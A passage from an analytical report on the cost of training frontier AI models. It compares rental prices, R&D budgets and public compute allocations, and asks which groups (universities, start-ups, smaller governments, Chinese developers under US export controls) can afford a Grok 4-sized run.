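| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6% |

On these figures, R&D compute cost 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, compared with 1.2 to 4 times in Cottier and colleagues' study. The two ratios measure different things, because the company figures include research for future models and for products that were never released, while Cottier and colleagues tried to isolate the work behind one model. The companies' shares for final runs are also rough. If OpenAI had spread its research spending over four years rather than two, its final runs would make up about 7% of the total. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video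 model, Hailuo, whose training compute Denain and Wu had to guess.

These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation. Experiments leave chips idle between jobs and while engineers look for faults, so they perform fewer FLOP per dollar than a well-tuned final run.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, far more than the cost of a run like Grok 4's. Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that at least $5.93 billion of that went to training, research and internal use. If final runs took the same 10% to 23% of that $5.93 billion as at the three companies above, they cost Anthropic between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months. By the third quarter, Anthropic was spending nearly $10 billion on compute, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

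### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model for $5.576 million, about a hundredth of Grok 4's estimated cost. The figure is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for just under two months. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links that NVIDIA made for China under US export rules. The total covers the main training and later stages of the released model but, according to DeepSeek's technical report, excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data.

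The reported hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as Beam. To finish in the reported hours, the chips had to run at about 35% of their dense peak speed. This is the top of the range that Denain and Wu assume for H800s, so DeepSeek's engineers achieved a good but realistic speed. Across Denain and Wu's full ranges for throughput and price, a run of this size would cost between $4 million and $18 million.

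The $2 price was also reasonable, since one-year H100 contracts cost about $2.30 in mid-2024 and $1.95 the following spring. The run would cost $7.4 million at the May 2026 contract price and only $34 million even at Azure's list price.

Critics object to comparing V3's $5.6 million with the total budgets of American companies. In January 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund, had bought about $1.6 billion of servers. That figure is no better as a price for V3, because it covers hardware bought for every purpose, including the fund's trading. At $250,000 per server, including the network, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about $64 million to buy.

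In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, so DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He considered DeepSeek's V3 a real advance in efficiency, but roughly in line with the rate at which training costs were already falling. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but he was right to compare the cost of one final training run with that of another.

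DeepSeek also benefited from arriving later. Denain and Wu note that a company behind the frontier can copy methods that others have paid to discover, or train on the output of stronger models. MiniMax's high share of spending on final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it is right. If V3's final run made up 10% to 23% of the model's R&D compute, all of that R&D compute cost DeepSeek between $25 million and $58 million.

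### Public allocations as a share of the run

The largest allocations that governments offer to ordinary applicants provide about 1% of the compute used in the Grok 4 training run. The table compares these allocations with the two estimates of the run's chip-hours and treats every chip as an H100.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Share of 246 million | Share of 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| MareNostrum 5, stated ceiling per project | 4.64 million | 1.9% | 1.2% |
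| MareNostrum 5, twelve months at the monthly limit | 4.07 million | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| South Korea, 256 H200s for a year | 2.24 million | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Winner of the EU's Frontier AI Grand Challenge, 760–1,440 chips for a year | 6.7–12.6 million | 2.7–5.1% | 1.7–3.2% |
| Sarvam in India, whole project at the portal rate | about 16 million | 6.6% | 4.0% |

Granted's copy of the call sets a monthly limit, so the second row is the real maximum for MareNostrum 5. At that rate, supplying 400 million hours would take 98 years. South Korea's alternative of 128 B200s, also reported by Lokmat Times, would supply slightly more compute than the 256 H200s. The Grand Challenge row may understate the winner's share because some of EuroHPC's newer chips are faster than an H100.

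These allocations look much larger when compared with DeepSeek-V3's final training run. Twelve months at MareNostrum 5's limit would provide 46% more GPU-hours than that run used, and the South Korean allocation would provide 80% as many. To match V3, a team would also need DeepSeek's efficiency. At the 20% of peak that the Mecellem developers reached on MareNostrum 5, the full allocation would yield 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, about nine-tenths of V3's total, with nothing left for experiments.

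### How many months a price gap is worth

Because the cost of a frontier run rises every year, a developer with a fixed budget can afford one only for a while. A lower price lets it keep up for longer, by

months gained = 12 × ln(price ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth in cost)

where the price ratio is the higher price divided by the lower one. The table uses four growth rates. The lowest comes from *Memory Scarcity*, whose authors assume that frontier compute grows 2.5-fold a year while the cost of each FLOP falls by a quarter. The highest is Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in Anthropic's total compute spending, which includes the cost of serving customers.

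| Yearly growth in cost | Price ratio 1.18 | Price ratio 1.9 | Price ratio 3 | Price ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (scenario model) | 3 months | 12 months | 21 months | 44 months |
| 2.4-fold (frontier runs since 2016) | 2 months | 9 months | 15 months | 32 months |
| 3.5-fold (frontier runs since 2020) | 2 months | 6 months | 11 months | 22 months |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's compute spending) | 1 month | 5 months | 10 months | 20 months |

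List prices for clusters booked for a few weeks differ by a factor of 1.18, and a one-year contract is priced at 1.9 times a hyperscaler's own cost. A saving of either size would delay a developer's exit by a year at most. A tenfold discount, which is available only through a subsidy or when measured against list prices, would delay it by at least 20 months but less than four years.

A price increase shortens the time a developer can keep up with frontier training runs. The one-year contract price of an H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.65 in May 2026. At the rates frontier runs are growing, a developer that had to sign a new contract in May could keep up for four to six months less.

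## Who cannot afford frontier training, and is price the reason?

The lowest rental quote for H100 servers in late 2026 was about $2.05 per GPU-hour, on a five-year contract near Shanghai. At that price, a run the size of Grok 4 would cost $500 million to $820 million. Few organisations outside the largest technology companies could pay that, so a lower hourly price would not be enough for most groups to train at that scale.

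Five barriers can keep a developer out:

- hourly price: it could pay for the run at a lower rate, but not at the rate suppliers offer
- total sum: it could not pay for the run even at the lowest rate
- credit and minimum order: it could pay for the run, but suppliers want a longer commitment, a large prepayment or a guarantor
- availability: it has the money and the credit, but no supplier has enough connected chips free
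- legal eligibility: suppliers have the chips, but the law stops them from serving this customer

Credit matters because a training run lasts months, while contracts with low hourly prices last years. By the larger estimate, training Grok 4 would take 167,000 H100s for 100 days, but renting those chips for five years at $2.05 an hour each would cost $15 billion. Even a one-year contract would cost $3.9 billion at May 2026 prices, and a customer paying a quarter of that in advance would owe almost $1 billion on signing.

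| Group | First barrier to a frontier run | Could it train one at $2.05 an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers | Total sum | No |
| Non-profit labs | Total sum | No |
| Start-ups | Credit and minimum order | Only a few of the richest |
| Mid-sized companies | Total sum | No |
| Governments of smaller or poorer countries | Total sum | A few, with most of their AI budget |
| Chinese developers | Legal eligibility | The largest could |

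### Who has the compute now

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents. The median estimates range from 615,000 for SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, to 1.74 million for OpenAI. A 100-day training run on 167,000 H100s would occupy about a tenth of OpenAI's compute, or just over a quarter of SpaceXAI's.

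OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, mostly from the hyperscalers. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A lab can therefore reach the frontier without owning chips if it can sign contracts worth billions of dollars.

Governments and universities used to own more AI supercomputing performance than companies. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Companies owned less than 40% of the total performance in 2019 and about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7-fold a year and that of the leading public ones 1.9-fold, so the ratio between them grew by about 40%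 a year. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and because governments publish more about their machines than companies do, the true public share is probably even smaller.

### Universities and non-profit labs

The usual picture of academic compute comes from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 50 researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud compute. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not run a job across several servers. Respondents came through word of mouth, Twitter and academic Slack channels, so people frustrated by their compute may have been more likely to answer.

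*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, points to the same number of chips. It covers 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing between 2020 and 2025, and measures compute as the combined peak speed of the largest set of GPUs each paper reported. In 2025, the median was 1,248 trillion FLOP per second, which equals four A100s or about 1.3 H100s. Among papers that stated a number of GPUs, 11.7% used nine or more. Only 38.5% of all the papers gave both the type and number of GPUs, and the sample includes papers from companies, which tend to report more compute.

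Training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours by the lower estimate. Eight H100s, the most that Khandelwal and colleagues consider common in universities, would need 3,500 years to supply that many.

A university can still train small models from scratch. Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, originally took three days to train on 64 GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues calculated from timed training steps that four A100s could repeat the training in 41 days with default software settings, or 18 days with the best settings they found. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take 32 days on eight H100s. At this scale the hourly price does matter. An eight-chip A100 machine cost less than $200,000 to buy, excluding electricity and staff, while reserving one at AWS for five years cost about $650,000. Most survey respondents relied on machines their institution owned, and some waited two or three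 days to use them.

The total cost of a frontier training run is out of reach even for rich university departments. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that a US computing department at the 90th percentile spent $45.5 million on all its research in 2025, which is 5% to 9% of the cost of a Grok 4-sized run at $2.05 per GPU-hour. Spending at the 25th percentile barely changed in the latest year. In states that win little federal research money, the median top-tier research university spent $6.1 million on computing research, compared with $14.9 million elsewhere.

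Free public compute removes the hourly price but doesn't reach everyone. The NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. ACCESS, an older US programme that allocates time on academic supercomputers, has served more than 2,000 institutions. Top-tier research universities accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time on national systems between 2014 and 2023. Those universities also employ many of the researchers who need such machines, so these figures alone don't prove that others were shut out. Allen and Taufer point to the work of writing proposals and budgets, which a lecturer with a heavy teaching load and no grant office has to do alone. The award that funds ACCESS ends in 2027, and its replacement is still unsettled.

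Non-profit labs have more money than most departments but face the same barrier. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA committed $152 million to an open-model project led by the Allen Institute for AI, one of the best-funded non-profit labs. If the institute spent all of it on chips at $2.05 an hour, it would get 74 million H100-hours, 19–30% of what Grok 4 needed. The money also has to cover several years of salaries and experiments. Borrowing the rest would be difficult, because a lab that gives its models away has little income to repay a lender.

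### Start-ups and mid-sized companies

A start-up may be unable to get a few hundred chips even if it has the money. The start-ups' complaints in Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* are mostly about supply. Arcee, a start-up that builds open models, lost a deal for both capital and compute when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian model developer Cohere, says suppliers cancel announced capacity or build much less than they announced. Some start-ups have signed with providers that lack proper security because they could find no one better.

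Minimum orders exclude other buyers. Microsoft asked customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 for a year, according to Exame's *Startups sufocadas* (2026). At SemiAnalysis' July price of $6.75 an hour for a GB300, that order would cost $59 million. Microsoft also gave priority to the roughly 1,000 companies that spent most on its cloud, and could withdraw chips that stood idle for a few hours. A start-up that trains in bursts would find it hard to keep its chips busy enough.

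For the better-funded start-ups, the first obstacle to a frontier run is getting credit. Investors valued Cohere at $6.8 billion in 2025. A Grok 4-sized run at $2.05 an hour would cost 7% to 12% of that, which such a company might be able to raise. But that hourly price requires a five-year contract, which would cost more than twice Cohere's valuation. A new company can overcome this obstacle. xAI, founded in 2023, was running Colossus by March 2025, with 200,000 chips and a hardware cost that Pilz and colleagues put at $7 billion, though few founders can raise money on the terms Elon Musk can.

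Mid-sized companies usually want chips to run or adapt models. Kawale and Srivastav (2026), in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip*, describe Juspay, an Indian payments company whose managers would like to spend more on GPUs but expect to wait three to six months for them. Microsoft's minimum order would cost more than eight times Juspay's first annual profit of ₹62 crore (about $6.9 million).

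One investor whom Kawale and Srivastav interviewed says start-ups can generally afford compute in their first year, thanks to free cloud credits. Another says an engineering team can lose a whole quarter waiting three or four months for a chip, which hurts far more than using an older one. Three-year commitments secure capacity sooner, but a young company can't predict its needs that far ahead. India had a queue for chips in October even though most of the subsidised GPUs on its government portal had stood idle in February, so a low official price did not guarantee access.

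Some of the shortage may come from hoarding. Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs, found that 95% of the GPU capacity set aside by thousands of organisations was idle, according to Exame. Cast AI benefits commercially from a high figure, but organisations might plausibly keep unused chips for fear of losing their place in the queue.

### Governments of smaller and poorer countries

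Most countries have no cloud data centres with AI chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* cites researchers who counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. Of these, 132 in 33 countries had AI chips. Only 24 of those countries had infrastructure for training.

The countries that do have chips differ widely in how many. In the dataset compiled by Pilz and colleagues, systems in the United States had the performance of 850,000 H100s in March 2025, compared with 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The true totals were probably five to ten times higher. A government without local data centres can still train a model by renting compute in another country, but it then depends on a foreign company and the laws that bind that company.

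The total cost is a more basic problem. India's five-year budget for subsidised compute, about $507 million, would barely pay for one run at the lower estimate and $2.05 an hour. South Korea spent roughly $1 billion on 13,000 GPUs. If all of them were B200s, they would match the peak speed of about 30,000 H100s and take 11 to 18 months to repeat the Grok 4 run, during which nobody else could use them. A rich country could therefore reach the scale of a 2025 frontier run, but only by diverting compute from the researchers and small companies its programme was meant to help. A poor country could not afford the total at any market price.

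Some governments now face a legal barrier too. A US rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Shipments to buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them every month. A US cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Brazil more easily than the Brazilian government can.

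### Chinese developers under export controls

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced NVIDIA chips to China since 2022. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. But by April, no H200s had reached China because the two governments disagreed about the conditions of sale, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Under BIS guidance (2026), the licence requirement also covers companies outside China whose ultimate parent is Chinese.

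Chinese companies could still rent compute in foreign data centres until November. ChinaTalk estimates that they rented the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad, roughly a fifth of their total compute. The share rises to a third for compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because the rented chips are in larger clusters than domestic ones. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites a higher estimate for all compute, about 30%, from the research firm Hutong. These estimates are hard to reconcile exactly because no one publishes a full count and ChinaTalk's own estimate in April was above a third.

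The November rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Running all year, 760 H100s supply 6.7 million GPU-hours, which is 2.4 times what DeepSeek-V3's final run used but at most 2.7% of what Grok 4 needed. A single site below the threshold could therefore train an efficient smaller model, but not a frontier model.

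The rule affected companies before anyone knew how strictly the government would enforce it. Tencent's president said developing a future model could take longer, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might reduce its plans for new data centres. Bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian site that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Oracle had already cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent.

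Suppliers also treated Chinese customers differently when the law did not require it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that NVIDIA told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese companies. NVIDIA has not confirmed this. One source said that Moonshot, a Chinese model developer, received a proposal to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a foreign company would. Upfront payment terms can therefore be a barrier for Chinese developers even when they find a legal supplier.

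### What the controls did to prices

Export controls have raised the price of new chips inside China far more than the price of old ones. An eight-chip B300 server cost about 4 million yuan there in late 2025 and 7 million in April 2026, when the US price was about $550,000. Caijing's *倒卖B300*, an article about Shenzhen resellers of these servers, reports offers above 15 million yuan in September and 17 million in October. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million in November.

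The table converts these prices at seven yuan to the dollar and spreads them over five years at 10% interest. It leaves out electricity, space and staff.

| Eight-chip B300 server | Price | Hardware cost per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| United States, April 2026 | $0.55 million | $2.07 |
| China, late 2025 | $0.57 million | $2.15 |
| China, April 2026 | $1.0 million | $3.76 |
| China, asking price, September 2026 | $2.1 million | $8.07 |
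| China, asking price, October 2026 | $2.4 million | $9.14 |
| China, highest asking price, November 2026 | $3.4 million | $12.80 |

In April, a B300 server in China rented for as much as 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, or $4.65 per GPU-hour, a little above the cost of the hardware. By October, a buyer in China paying the asking price would have spent more on the hardware alone than customers outside China paid in rent. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* puts the average B300 rent outside China at $7.72 per GPU-hour at the end of that month. Renting abroad was the cheaper legal option, which helps explain why Chinese companies did it so much.

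After the new rule, the same rental index fell 7% to $7.19 as Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers looked for American ones. The price had already started to fall in October, so the rule cannot explain all of the decline. Liquid Compute, which publishes the index, is also building an exchange for compute. Still, barring some customers from buying should lower the price for the rest, and the data fit that.

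H100s have not followed the same pattern. The quote of $2.05 an hour near Shanghai was below the $2.74 paid for completed rentals at neoclouds elsewhere in October. Chinese developers content with older chips already in the country can rent them at hourly prices among the lowest in the world.

A frontier run on B300s would need 176 million chip-hours, assuming the same 35% throughput share as before. The hardware would cost about $1.6 billion at October's Chinese asking price and $360 million at the US price. Alibaba or Tencent could pay the difference, but probably could not find the servers. A 100-day run would take about 9,200. A reseller whom Caijing followed had heard that there were 1,000 in Shenzhen, but others told him that the city was full of middlemen and fraudsters. He spent nearly two months there without completing a sale. One owner would sell him a single server only if he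 also ordered eight for later delivery.

Chinese demand this year was well above 5 million chips, but the supply of domestically designed chips was at most 3.5 million, according to Tom's Hardware.

The controls slow Chinese developers but don't stop them. If 1.2 million rented H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute for advanced training, losing all of them would leave 2.4 million, 14 times as many as a Grok 4-sized run needs at once. But the remaining compute is split among many companies, much of it serves customers, and some is in clusters too small for such a run. ChinaTalk models the delay by the end of 2028 as a little over one month for every 10% of rented compute that the rule stops. The six-month delay in its headline would require stopping about half.

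That is far from certain. The rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see, and officials have not decided how broadly to interpret the exemption. The operator of the two largest sites that serve Chinese customers in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance. Chips may also reach Chinese users through intermediaries. The model measures compute rather than the quality of AI models, and a developer that copies others' methods can narrow the gap in quality faster than the gap in compute.

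### Training spread over many sites and owners

Developers who can't get enough chips in one place might combine chips from several. Pilz and colleagues cite reports that Google and OpenAI have already done this, training Gemini 1.0 and GPT-4.5 across several supercomputers. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 185 million GPU-hours, three-quarters of the lower figure for Grok 4, so training at several sites works at close to the largest known scale when one company controls them all. Pilz and colleagues expect the practice to spread because power is scarce. They project that the largest system in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

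Separate owners with ordinary internet connections face a harder problem. Chips in a normal run exchange results at every step, and for a model the size of Llama 3 405B one full exchange is 810 gigabytes, which takes 1.8 hours to send at one gigabit per second. Distributed methods therefore let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. Compressing the changes to a quarter of their size shortens each exchange to 27 minutes. Less frequent exchanges reduce communication but can make the final model worse, because the copies drift apart in between.

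The start-up Prime Intellect used this approach in late 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. The run used up to 14 servers at once, each with eight H100s, across three continents. It processed a trillion training tokens, which works out to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about 1/55 of the compute used to train Reflection's Beam and less than 1/8,000 of that used for Grok 4. Later runs of this kind have been larger, but the gap is very wide.

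The method helps most with availability and minimum orders, since it can use small groups of chips that no large customer wants. It does not reduce the amount of computation, so someone still has to pay for hundreds of millions of GPU-hours. Matching the larger estimate for Grok 4 with donated university chips would take nearly 42,000 groups lending four H100s each for 100 days, and most groups have no H100s. Memory is also an obstacle. A model the size of Llama 3 405B is too big for one server, so every site that keeps its own copy needs several servers with a fast network between them.

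Splitting a run across data centres would not easily get round the November rule either. According to ChinaTalk, the threshold applies to each data centre, so a run on 167,000 H100s would need about 220 sites just below it. Each site would also have to answer questions about its customers or risk being treated as in violation.

### Would cheaper compute widen access?

Advocates of cheaper compute can cite the academic survey, in which most respondents rated their access at three out of five or lower. A price cut helps such users immediately because they can scale their work to their budget, using the extra GPU-hours to train larger models and repeat more experiments.

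A price cut would help much less at the frontier. Halving the $2.05 price would still leave a bill of $250 million to $410 million, five to nine times the annual research spending of a US computing department at the 90th percentile. Below the frontier, the idle chips in India and the uneven use of free computing time in the United States suggest that simpler application processes and technical help would also widen access. The people who gain most from a price cut alone already know how to get and use a cluster.

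Others argue that capital, staff and data matter more than compute. Staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined. Good engineers also make compute cheaper. DeepSeek reached about 35% of peak speed on its H800s, while the Mecellem developers reached 20% on H100s. At the same hourly price, DeepSeek's higher rate would make each FLOP 43% cheaper, though the two teams had different models and machines. Data can also hold a company back. An Indian technology executive cited both data and compute as reasons his firm adapts existing models.

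But a lab cannot simply replace one of these with another. Capital matters largely because it buys compute, and researchers tend to go where they will have compute to use. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told a team that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and soon afterwards he left for OpenAI, according to Hindustan Times. He may have had other reasons for leaving, but the episode shows that even a very rich company can run short of compute for good researchers.

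### Do most groups need a frontier run?

If a developer publishes an open model that is only months behind the best, a company can avoid the cost of frontier training by adapting that model for a tiny fraction of the price. Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on GPUs it controls. Most academics in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues used their chips to adapt or run models, or to train small ones.

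Academic success, measured by citations, doesn't depend heavily on compute either. Chen and colleagues found that, from 2020 to 2023, the 20% of papers with the most GPU capacity had 84% to 90% of the capacity but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers with ten times the capacity ranked 3.5 percentage points higher in citations among papers on the same topic from the same year. The analysis covers only published papers that reported their GPUs, so it leaves out experiments that researchers never attempted because they lacked chips.

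Some questions also require training from scratch. When OpenAI's CLIP, a model that links images and text, performed well in 2021, researchers credited its training objective. Controlled experiments later showed that the objective explained less of the performance than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field learned this late partly because few groups could afford such experiments, which need far less compute than a frontier run but can't be done with a downloaded model alone.

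The other weakness of relying on open models is that someone has to keep paying for them. Many come from Chinese companies, and the United States is trying to reduce those companies' access to advanced chips. An analysis cited by ChinaTalk finds signs that four Chinese labs used Blackwell chips for six leading models, and the labs could only have rented or smuggled those chips. If the restrictions work, companies that depend on these models may wait longer for new ones, even if they are outside China and have never rented a restricted chip.

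### Does concentration make oversight easier?

A regulator can watch a few large data centres more easily than thousands of small ones, and the November rule relies on this. About 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three Johor data centres, so a few licences could cover most of it. A frontier run also needs so many connected chips that it is hard to hide. This advantage would shrink if training on chips spread across many owners became practical at that scale.

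Concentrated ownership of compute helps officials control it only if they can see what the owners are doing and are willing to act. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under criminal investigation in the United States, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of NVIDIA chips, so even large purchases can escape control for a time. With so few suppliers, a lab or government that loses access to one has few alternatives, and a supplier can favour its own projects over a customer's.

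Companies now own most of the compute, which also leaves public bodies with less of their own to check companies' claims. The largest users do not have to publish how much they use, and of the five labs, only OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity over time. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind's compute is 1.0 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so outsiders do not know it to within a factor of two.
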